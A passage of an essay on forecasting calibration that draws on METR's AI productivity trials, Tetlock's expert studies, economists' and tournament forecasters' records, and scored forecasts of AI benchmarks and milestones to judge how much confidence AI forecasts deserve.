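The developers could tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, with or without AI. But they were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. A developer does each task only once, so she never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share prompting, waiting and checking the output. Some told the researchers that working this way took less effort, which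 would be easy to mistake for working faster.

The mistake may also have caused some of the delay. Developers were allowed but not required to use AI, so one who knew exactly when it would slow her down could have avoided the delay by not using it at those times.

Outsiders made less accurate forecasts. Becker and colleagues described the experiment to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate predictions. The economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%. If working closely with AI made people overrate it, the machine-learning experts should have been further off than the economists, but they weren't. Both groups had some reason to expect a large effect, since earlier experiments on simpler or artificial programming tasks had found that AI made people 21% to 56% faster. The researchers asked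 only for a single best guess, so the forecasts cannot show whether anyone was too certain.

METR (2025) wrote in a post on its communications that it considered the developers' misjudgement a much more robust finding than the slowdown. The slowdown estimate came from only 16 developers, who knew their projects unusually well, and its confidence interval ran from 2% to 39%. The raw gap was 34% before Becker and colleagues adjusted for slightly harder tasks in the AI group.

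The tools then improved. METR (2026) started a second experiment in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The table shows all the figures for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| | Minutes with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 | |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 | |
| Developers' forecast | 76 | |
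| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 | |
| Measured, early 2025 | 119 | 102–139 |
| Measured in the second experiment, returning developers | 82 | 62–109 |
| Measured in the second experiment, new developers | 96 | 85–109 |

METR considers the newer figures unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, so some refused to take part. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than it measured.

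Taken at face value, the returning developers' speedup was by then about as large as the one they had wrongly believed they had in early 2025, so their earlier belief may have been premature rather than simply wrong. But the interval is wide enough to include no speedup, and the update doesn't compare the new measurements with what the developers believed, so it can't show whether their self-knowledge improved.

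People's reports of their own gains have grown. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR considers the value of the work more important than speed, and the median respondent put that value at 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI, depending on the wording of the question. Only about 2% of the people who received a cold email from METR replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR's researchers could inspect the public output of two of them and were confident that both had claimed too much.

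METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in the survey. Its researchers weakly favor the explanation that their colleagues knew about the earlier trial and lowered their estimates because of it. If so, learning about a bias in self-assessment may reduce it, even in people who work on AI. But the staff may have lowered their estimates too far, or AI may help less in their jobs.

### From one's own work to the future of a technology

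None of these researchers selected people for their views on transformative AI. They studied students, online volunteers, programmers and other professionals, and asked them about something they had just done or claimed to know. A forecast of transformative AI is instead about a process outside the forecaster that will unfold over years. People can be bad at one of these judgements and good at the other, since even Becker's developers made one judgement well and another badly about the same task on the same morning.

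Suppose a programmer in the spring of 2025 believed that AI had made her 20% faster, and therefore predicted that it would transform programming within two years. Her evidence was poor, but her prediction depended on how quickly the tools would improve, and we can learn almost nothing about that from her misjudgement of her own speed.

It is unclear whether overestimating oneself should make someone an advocate or a sceptic of transformative AI. In one experiment in Koch's review, with 249 participants, people who overestimated their own competence relied on AI too little and rejected good advice from it. Such people might easily become sceptics. If overconfident people are split between the two groups, we can't use studies of overconfidence in the general population to determine which group has more of them.

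This evidence bears directly on the first of the advocates' three claims that Williams identified, that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI. Some of the support for that claim comes from AI developers' reports of how much AI already helps them. METR notes that Anthropic had published such surveys of its own staff, two with fewer than 20 respondents and one that polled 130 people on the company's internal chat. The trial gives us reason to distrust reports like these, and a forecaster who uses them to model future progress will carry the error into the forecast.

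Developers in the 2025 trial believed that AI made them work 1.25 times as fast, but their true speed was about 0.84 times normal, so they overstated it by a factor of about 1.5. If the median respondent in METR's 2026 survey exaggerated by the same factor, a claimed threefold speedup would really be twofold. There is no particular reason to think that the factor has stayed the same. It could have shrunk as the gains became too large to be imaginary, or grown as people used AI for more work that they would never have bothered to do without it. But a twofold speedup would still be a big effect, and citing the 2025 trial to show that AI gives programmers nothing would then be a worse mistake than the respondents' exaggeration.

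## How well calibrated experts are in other fields

The programmers in METR's trial misjudged their own work. Researchers have also kept long records of how well experts forecast events outside their control, mostly in politics, economics and the weather. The experts did very badly in some of these records and surprisingly well in others. Nobody can yet check most forecasts of transformative AI, so the differences between these records are probably the best guide to how much certainty such a forecast deserves.

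### Political experts

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Harford (2026) remarks in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that this was odd, because it left unclear what the word "expert" meant. Tetlock recruited 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics, and he collected their forecasts until 2003. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert assigned a probability to each. The experts made about 27,000 forecasts containing about 82,000 probabilities. Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

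Tetlock compared the experts' forecasts with some very simple rules. The average expert was roughly as accurate as a rule that gives each of the three possible answers the same chance. Another rule assumes that the recent trend will continue, and the experts did not clearly beat it in any area. They did beat undergraduates who had read only short briefings, but experts forecasting outside their own subject did as well as the specialists.

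The economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock had left out the easy questions, on which experts would have comfortably beaten chance. He was right that the study doesn't show that experts know nothing. But the difficulty of the questions doesn't excuse overconfidence, because an expert who finds a question hard can give a probability of 40% instead of 90%.

Tetlock used a questionnaire to place the experts on a scale between "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and are more willing to doubt them. Foxes were more accurate and better calibrated. The worst forecasts came from hedgehogs with extreme views making long-range predictions about their own specialty, where they presumably had the most material for a persuasive story. Experts who appeared more often in the media also tended to be less accurate.

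Calling someone a hedgehog is a guess until they have filled in the questionnaire. That applies to an advocate who seems like one because he expects more computing power to solve every remaining problem, and to a sceptic who seems like one because he answers every new result with the argument that language models can't really reason.

Tetlock's trend rule complicates using his study against the advocates, because the rule predicted better than the experts did, and much of the advocates' case also consists of extending trends. Alexander, for example, argues from the steady improvement of the GPT models. But Tetlock's rule extended the trend in a quantity to predict that same quantity a few years later. A forecaster who predicts a transformed economy from rising test scores also needs a theory of how one leads to the other, and the study gives no reason to trust experts' theories.

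### What the experts said when they were wrong

Tetlock went back to experts whose predictions had failed and asked what they now thought. Few of them changed their minds by as much as their own earlier statements implied they should. He catalogued seven defences:

- The conditions attached to the prediction were never met, for instance because a government didn't properly carry out the reforms that were supposed to work.
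- Something from outside, which nobody could have foreseen, upset an otherwise sound forecast.
- "I was almost right." Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power could point out that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded.
- Only the timing was off. Canada had not broken up yet, but it still would.
- Politics is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast, so a failed forecast proves nothing.
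- It was the right mistake to make, since overestimating the Soviet Union was safer than underestimating it.
- The forecast gave the outcome a low probability, and improbable things sometimes happen.

Any of these defences can be true, and the last follows from using probabilities. But the experts applied them selectively. Those who had been wrong often argued that history had nearly gone their way, while those who had been right seldom conceded that they had nearly been wrong. Tetlock also rescored the forecasts with partial credit for near misses and for events that came late. This narrowed the gap between hedgehogs and foxes, but only very generous credit closed it.

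Two of the defences need special care in arguments about AI. Advocates and sceptics disagree about timing, so a forecast that gets the timing wrong can't be defended by saying "only the timing was off". That defence is reasonable when the forecast's main claim was that something would happen eventually. Someone who warned of a catastrophe that never came may also say that it was the right mistake, because it is better to prepare too early than too late. This can be an excellent reason to prepare, but it doesn't make the probability they gave any more accurate.

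### Economists and finance chiefs

Since 1968, forecasters of the American economy have contributed to the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They give a single best guess and probabilities for a set of ranges, such as inflation between 2.5% and 2.9%. Don Moore and Sandy Campbell analysed 16,559 of these forecasts. The forecasters were on average 53% confident but were right 23% of the time, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024). When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time.

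Campbell and Moore found that the economists they studied were much too sure of themselves but showed little sign of consistent optimism, according to Psychology & Psychiatry Journal's *Study Results from University of California Berkeley Update Understanding of Psychology* (2024).

Marco Del Negro, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, analysed the same survey in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?* (2024). With two co-authors he took the forecasts of growth and inflation from 1982 to 2022 and worked out how uncertain each forecaster claimed to be. He then compared this with the errors:

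Ratio = average of (squared forecast error / variance the forecaster stated)

A ratio of 1 means a forecaster judges her own uncertainty correctly, and a higher ratio means she is overconfident. The economists' ratio was between 2 and 4 for forecasts one to two years ahead. It was below 1 for forecasts less than a year ahead, so at that range they were, if anything, slightly underconfident.

A ratio of 4 means that errors were typically twice as large as the forecaster allowed for. If errors follow a bell curve, this forecaster's 80% ranges contain the outcome only about 48% of the time, compared with about 64% for a ratio of 2.

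These estimates are rough. For growth, the ratio is clearly above 1 only for forecasts more than six quarters ahead. For inflation, the margin of error includes 1 at every forecast horizon. The pattern holds when Del Negro leaves out the pandemic years, but he warns that the results depend heavily on the method used to turn a forecaster's answers into a measure of uncertainty.

That may be why his results are milder than Campbell and Moore's. If we treat their 53% as the probability of a range around the forecaster's best guess, Del Negro's worst case, a ratio of 4, would reduce the hit rate to about 28%. That is still better than the 23% average that Campbell and Moore report. In both analyses, these professionals are overconfident at longer range, but the degree of overconfidence is uncertain.

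Finance chiefs seem to be at least as badly calibrated. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey studied more than 13,300 of their forecasts of the American stock market, taken from ten years of surveys. The executives gave ranges they were 80% sure would contain the coming year's return, but only 36% of the returns fell inside them, according to Carrier Management (2013), an insurance trade publication. Institutional Investor's *CFOs Think They Know More Than They Do* reports that a later study by some of the same researchers found even more overconfidence, though the executives learned somewhat from experience.

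### Forecasters who were well calibrated

In 2011 IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, began a tournament in which five research teams forecast world events. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers on Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project. The forecasts answered 344 questions, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognize a Palestinian state by a certain date. IARPA tried to leave out events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening, so the questions were not easy.

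On average the volunteers were 65.4% sure of the answer they thought most likely, and they were right 63.3% of the time. They were therefore overconfident by about 2 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 3%), compared with 30 points for Campbell and Moore's economists. The volunteers' overconfidence was concentrated in their most confident forecasts. They were right only 84% of the time when they were absolutely certain, compared with 90% when they said they were 95% sure, and certainty did the most harm soon after a question opened.

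Moore and colleagues randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in online teams of about 15, with or without an hour of training in probability. Trained volunteers were warned about overconfidence and taught to ask how often similar events had happened before.

| | Average confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 points |
| Alone, trained | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 points |
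| In a team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 points |
| In a team, trained | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 points |

Working in teams mainly made people more accurate. Training mainly made them less sure, and the effects of an hour of training lasted for most of a year.

The volunteers also rated their own expertise on each question. Those who rated themselves highly were not noticeably more accurate or better calibrated. In the second year, they were asked which fifth of the forecasters they belonged to, and the average answer was 2.44 when it should have been 3. They were slightly too sure of their forecasts but ranked themselves too low among the forecasters, as Moore and Healy's theory predicts for a hard task.

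This record also reflects some selection. The Good Judgment Project did so much better than the other four teams that IARPA stopped funding those teams after two years. Its figures show how well carefully organised volunteers can do, and probably overstate how well amateurs forecast in general.

Moore and colleagues compare their volunteers with American weather forecasters, whom the meteorologist Allan Murphy and the statistician Robert Winkler studied in the 1970s and found to be well calibrated. The weather forecasters had an average Brier score of 0.13 when predicting whether it would rain or snow the next day. The volunteers scored 0.14 in the last week before each question closed. The comparison slightly favors the volunteers, because many of the answers were nearly obvious by then.

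*Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* measures the calibration of a crowd's forecasts about disease outbreaks. It uses Murphy's reliability score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency. The crowd scored 0.0043 or 0.0015, depending on how finely the researchers grouped the forecasts. Taking square roots gives a typical gap of about 7 or 4 percentage points.

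### A million forecasts

The largest study of calibration appeared in the journal PNAS in October 2026. Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University and his colleagues studied 1,014,122 forecasts from the prediction markets Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold and the forecasting site Metaculus, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026). The forecasts covered ten years and twelve subjects, and were made from a few hours to several years ahead. Overall, the crowd was very well calibrated, and the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote "Can't beat that" in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026).

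According to the preprint *The knowability of the future*, forecasts become well calibrated early, when information is still scarce. NEWSru.co.il reports that good calibration was already visible a quarter of the way through a question's lifetime. Forecasts became more accurate after that mainly because people got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

Gilead's team found that the platforms systematically gave too high a probability to events involving war, international relations and technology, and too low a probability to events connected with elections. The technology result is the one relevant to AI, and it favors the sceptics, but it would be unwise to read it as a finding about AI progress.

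Technology questions on such sites include product launches, and a crowd that overestimates how many companies will meet their announced dates may still underestimate the products themselves.

There are other reasons to be careful about applying the study to individual advocates. The forecasts are averages over many people, and averaging cancels errors that would make each person look overconfident. *Forecasting Platforms*, a guide to such sites, points out that a crowd also has some of the fox's advantage of combining different perspectives. A million forecasts also amount to fewer than a million separate tests, because several contracts can depend on the same event and a single surprise may count many times. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), a study of Kalshi and Polymarket, groups contracts by event for this reason.

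### What separates the good records from the bad

| Forecasts | How far ahead | Feedback and reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetlock's political experts | Often years | Little of either | Persistently overconfident |
| Economists, one to two years ahead | 1–2 years | Regular feedback | Squared errors 2 to 4 times what they allowed for |
| Economists, under a year ahead | Under 1 year | Regular feedback | Slightly too cautious |
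| Finance chiefs | 1 year | Feedback once the year is over | 80% ranges contained 36% of outcomes |
| Tournament volunteers | 114 days on average | Scores and rankings | About 2 points overconfident |
| Weather forecasters | 1 day | Feedback the next day | Very well calibrated |
| Prediction platforms | Hours to years | Money or reputation | Well calibrated overall, with errors in some subjects |

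How far ahead experts forecast affects how well calibrated they are. Del Negro's results are the best evidence for this because they compare the same economists' forecasts at different horizons. But results from the platforms show that people can be well calibrated about distant events if they lower their confidence enough. The economists didn't lower theirs enough to account for how much harder the longer forecasts were.

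Clear questions help because they rule out some of the excuses that experts in Tetlock's research made for failed forecasts. But clarity isn't enough, since chief financial officers are poorly calibrated about stock market returns, which are easy to check. Repetition also helps, because it gives forecasters past cases to count. Meteorologists have seen thousands of days like tomorrow, while experts on the Soviet Union had no earlier Soviet collapse to study.

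The evidence that feedback improves calibration is weaker than it looks. Moore and colleagues suggest that Tetlock's experts did badly partly because they lacked prompt feedback, training, practice and rewards for accuracy. But the tournament volunteers were already well calibrated in their first month, with 59% confidence and 57% accuracy, when few of their questions could have closed to give them feedback. Further years of experience didn't improve their calibration. Perhaps they were careful from the start because they knew they would be scored. The tournament tested only training and teamwork by random assignment, so we can't say how much each of the other conditions contributes.

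Scoring also identifies good forecasters. One of the tournament's researchers wrote in Scientific American that after about twenty questions, the team could start giving more weight to the better forecasters. The public can do the same with people who have answered twenty clear questions about AI.

### What to assume about forecasts of benchmarks

A forecast of next year's best score on an AI benchmark meets most of these conditions. The answer is a number, it arrives within a year or two, and there are many benchmarks to practise on. People may dispute which version of a test counts or how much help the AI may have, but careful wording of the question prevents this. The forecast meets the condition of repetition least well, because results on different benchmarks are usually related.

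The closest comparison is with economists forecasting one to two years ahead. Before looking at an AI forecaster's own record, we should therefore assume that her ranges are too narrow by a factor of about 1.4 to 2, the square roots of Del Negro's ratios. If she gives an 80% range of 40 to 60 for a score, we might read it as 36 to 64, or even 30 to 70. This evidence gives us no reason to move the middle of the range. For forecasts a few weeks ahead, or for the average of a large crowd, we could fairly assume much better calibration. Twenty or so scored forecasts should begin to outweigh any of these assumptions.

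### What to assume about forecasts of AGI

A forecast of when AGI will arrive meets almost none of the conditions. People disagree about what would count as AGI, so a forecaster whose date passes can make many of the excuses Tetlock describes. AGI will arrive at most once, and the forecaster may wait decades for feedback. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for lessons in old forecasts of ten years or more and found it difficult to learn much, partly because so many were too vague to judge. Nobody can therefore give a reliable figure for how overconfident people are when they forecast this far ahead.

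Economists who are certain about the next year or two are often wrong, even on clear questions that they answer every quarter. Someone who is certain that AGI will arrive by 2030, or that it won't arrive this century, is forecasting under worse conditions, with no obvious reason to do better. That person is probably overconfident too, so it makes sense to treat either claim as one person's leaning and largely ignore the stated confidence.

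A forecaster can test her understanding by breaking the question into smaller ones. She might predict what AI will score on particular tests next year, how long a task it will be able to finish and how much companies will spend on computers, and let others score her predictions. Some AI forecasters do this, which Tetlock's experts mostly did not. Accurate predictions would be good evidence that she understands the trend, but weaker evidence that she knows whether it leads to AGI or how quickly society would change afterwards.

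Correcting for overprecision affects advocates and sceptics slightly differently. Suppose an advocate gives an 80% range of 2 to 8 years until AGI, with a middle estimate of 4, and a sceptic gives 25 to 100 years, with a middle estimate of 50. Each range runs from half the middle estimate to twice it. If both should be twice as wide on a logarithmic scale, which suits waiting times because they can't be negative, they should run from a quarter of the middle estimate to four times it. The advocate's range becomes 1 to 16 years, and the sceptic's about 12 to 200.

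The advocate must now take seriously that AGI may still not exist in the early 2040s, and the sceptic must take seriously that it may arrive in the late 2030s. Their original ranges were 17 years apart, but the corrected ranges overlap. A factor of two is probably too small for forecasts this long, since it comes from economists forecasting no more than two years ahead. A larger factor would make the ranges overlap more.

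## Forecasts of AI progress scored against what happened

Economists' errors are only indirect evidence about AI forecasters, some of whom have track records of their own by late 2026. Since 2022 several groups have made numerical forecasts with deadlines, mostly about test scores, mathematics and company revenue. In most cases AI exceeded their forecasts, including those of many people who expected a lot from it. The evidence on whether they were too sure of their forecasts is more mixed.

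### Forecasts made before ChatGPT

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. Its 169 participants, who were superforecasters and domain experts, made forecasts about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and tried to persuade each other. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers.

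One question asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Their Brier scores are:

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

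Domain experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

The worst possible Brier score is 1, and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The experts gave the event almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but they scored only slightly better because both groups thought it very unlikely.

These scores are a bit unfair, since 2025 is the cut-off date that makes the forecasts look worst. The same forecasts score almost perfectly on whether an AI would win gold by 2024. A fairer check uses several questions. If a forecaster judges her own uncertainty correctly, AI should beat her median estimate on about half of them, and the probability she gave to AI doing at least as well as it did should average about 50%.

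The tournament included three other AI benchmarks with known results. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU contains exam questions in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY contains questions about long passages.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' Brier score | Domain experts' Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
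| MATH result | 9.3% | 21.4% | 0.82 | 0.62 |
| MMLU result | 7.2% | 25% | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| QuALITY result | 20.1% | 43.5% | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Both groups gave probabilities below 50% on every question, so they leaned towards expecting too little progress. But there were only four questions, and the errors probably all came from language models improving faster than almost anyone foresaw in mid-2022.

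The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually captured. The domain experts forecast more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore come from optimism about their own technologies rather than from a better understanding of AI.

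Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would presumably have failed on the AI benchmarks, so this result is no reason to expect AI to stop improving. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but not enough to beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

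The institute also wanted to know whether short-run accuracy could show whose long-run warnings to trust. So far it can't, because the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The tournament therefore doesn't show that people who fear AI are better or worse forecasters. Many of the 38 questions had nothing to do with AI, however, so it could have missed a link between understanding AI and fearing it. A more direct test comes in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%.

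### Forecasts for 2025 by people who expected AGI soon

Judging by that 1%, few of the superforecasters held views close to the advocates'. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest surveyed people whose views were much closer, asking what AI would do by the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

Half of the 421 respondents expected that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and 90% expected this by 2040. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less.

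The survey covered benchmarks for machine-learning research (RE-Bench), fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified), hacking competitions (Cybench), ordinary computer use (OSWorld) and mathematics (FrontierMath). On RE-Bench, the starting code scores 0 and a human expert's result scores 1. Respondents could add an 80% range to each estimate.

| Question | When people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% ranges that contained the outcome |
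|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | 73.0% |

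These forecasts were good on the benchmarks. Only one median was too high, by seven points. If hype had distorted the judgment of people who expect AGI soon, their medians should have been much too high. In mid-2025, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) described respondents as "bullish" about RE-Bench, and by December the best score had slightly passed their median.

Some of this accuracy was luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while respondents were still answering, and the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was well below the final result before the announcement and somewhat above it afterwards, so the nearly perfect 40% forecast comes partly from two errors cancelling out. OSWorld's maintainers also changed most of its tasks in July, which makes its scores hard to compare. A few respondents forecast RE-Bench results above what appears to be the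 highest possible score, probably without checking what that was.

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who gave later dates, but the two groups were about equally accurate. On a leaderboard that ran from about −6 to 2, where higher is better, the first group averaged −0.014 for their benchmark forecasts and the second averaged +0.059. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 39% of the time.

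Nearly everyone in the survey expected human-level machines by 2040, so this doesn't compare advocates with sceptics. People may also forecast a late date for AGI for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, who co-founded the company Mechanize and has publicly argued that AGI is decades away. He differs from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, largely over how much can be learned from benchmarks about progress towards AGI. If that is why they disagree, scoring their benchmark forecasts won't show who is right.

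The respondents did less well at forecasting how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. Their median probabilities that the company would raise its risk level were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for biological, chemical and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. All three levels rose, so their average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by saying 50% each time. Their largest error was to give too low a probability for weapons, whereas critics might expect people who fear AI to exaggerate this sort of danger.

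### Whether the ranges were too narrow

A little over a third of the respondents to AI Digest's benchmark questions supplied a usable 80% range. When pooled, 81% of these ranges contained the outcome, almost exactly the intended share. For the questions about revenue and public concern, the pooled figure is 65%.

Del Negro's economists gave ranges that were too narrow by a factor of 1.4 to 2 when they forecast one to two years ahead. At that level of overconfidence, between 48% and 64% of outcomes would have fallen inside their ranges. Assuming that AI forecasters like these are equally overconfident is therefore too harsh for their benchmark forecasts a year ahead, but about right for their revenue forecasts. The people who gave ranges were probably more careful than those who didn't. All the forecasts also cover only 2025, and a slightly more unusual year could have made the same people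 look much worse.

In late 2024, Carlini gave readers of his website a 30-question quiz about 2027 and 2030. Their answers, by contrast, suggest overconfidence, because at least half of the 90% ranges they gave for the programming-contest question will miss the true answer, whatever it turns out to be.

Carlini thought nearly everyone was overconfident, whether they expected AGI to put everybody out of work or thought language models would never do anything useful. He didn't publish separate figures for the two camps, but there are signs of overconfidence on both sides. Some respondents were 90% sure that the best AI would rank below the middle of the field in a programming contest. Carlini thought o1, which already existed when he launched the quiz, would probably have ranked in the top half of some contests. At the other extreme, many people's ranges for unemployment left out 4%, which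 is close to no change, and some ranges started above 10%.

Two differences between the surveys could explain the contrast. AI Digest gave people the best current score and asked them to forecast one year ahead. Carlini's readers had to know the current state of AI themselves and forecast two to five years ahead. Some had outdated knowledge, and Carlini sympathized with them, since anyone who last tried a chatbot in early 2023 had good reason to think AI was bad at programming. Their ranges were too narrow partly because they didn't allow for gaps in their knowledge of current AI.

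Experts have the same problem, and a little arithmetic reveals it without any outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly questions more than 330 computer scientists, economists, and industry and policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another each make up roughly half of the total variation in their forecasts. For any set of numerical forecasts of one quantity:

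Average squared error of individuals = squared error of their average forecast + variance of their forecasts

Suppose a typical expert allows for a squared error of 1, and the disagreement between experts is equally large, so the last term is also 1. The experts are right about their own uncertainty only if the left side is 1 as well. That would require the average forecast to be exactly right every time, which no group manages. If the average forecast instead has a squared error of 1, the typical individual squared error is 2, and the experts' ranges are too narrow by a factor of about 1.4. This estimate is rough, because the half-and-half split is itself an average over very different questions, but it applies to the panel as a whole, including experts who expect little from AI.

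### Milestones that researchers placed decades away

The longest record of expert opinion comes from Katja Grace's surveys of researchers with papers at leading AI conferences, which she ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). The 2016 survey asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestseller. Alexander graded their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. By his count, they had predicted six milestones too early and six too late, and they were exactly right that AI would write good high-school history essays by 2023. The only result outside their 90% ranges was for the video game Angry Birds, at which AI still couldn't beat the best humans.

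The forecasts in the 2022 survey did much worse. By the time of Alexander's review in 2023, nine milestones had arrived before the researchers' median dates and none after. No milestone could have been late by then, because the earliest median date was 2024. It is more worrying that eight of the nine arrived so early that the researchers had given this less than a 10% chance. If the forecasts were well calibrated, we would expect only about three of the 32 milestones ever to arrive that early.

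Even this result needs some discounting, because the survey records one very large surprise rather than eight separate ones. Grace had kept the 2016 list unchanged, so three of the nine milestones had already happened when the researchers answered, which may have confused them. The researchers expected another five to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT met all five at once after three months.

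The answers also depend heavily on the wording. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would outperform humans at every task. When they asked the similar-sounding question of when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2116. The forecast for tasks was 17 years away when respondents named the year with a 50% chance, but 34 years away when they gave probabilities for fixed dates. The 2047 date, which combines both ways of asking, was also 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. People with settled views don't shift by decades when a question is rephrased, so many of these researchers were probably making up an answer on the spot, which makes them weak authorities for either camp.

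The researchers' largest known error concerns mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Todd reports that the median answer in the December 2024 survey was about 2054, roughly 30 years away.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The communities that maintain the checking software certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The 2024 median forecast of 2054 was therefore about 28 years too late, for a result that was less than two years away. Alpöge guided much of the approach, and a strict judge might want a proof that AI found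 without help, but that would be an odd reason to defend the 2054 forecast.

A median date doesn't show how sure each forecaster was. Two researchers could both have named 2054 as the year by which a solution was as likely as not, even if one gave a 10% chance of a solution by the end of 2026 and the other gave 0.1%. The early solution would have surprised the first researcher, but it would have shown that the second was badly overconfident.

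The median expert in the study by Murphy and colleagues gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The median forecast for 2030 was about 20% among both experts and superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster of the title, gave 40%, partly because the head of Google DeepMind had hinted that his company was close to a solution.

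Mayland gave only 2% for 2027 because he had read the question's rules. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute does, and the institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A proof from late 2026 cannot meet those conditions by the end of 2027. Panellists who said 2% should therefore get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004, even though AI has solved such a problem. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027 and now calls this "woefully off", but he will also score very well if he was answering the panel's question.

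### Forecasts that AI can beat ahead of time

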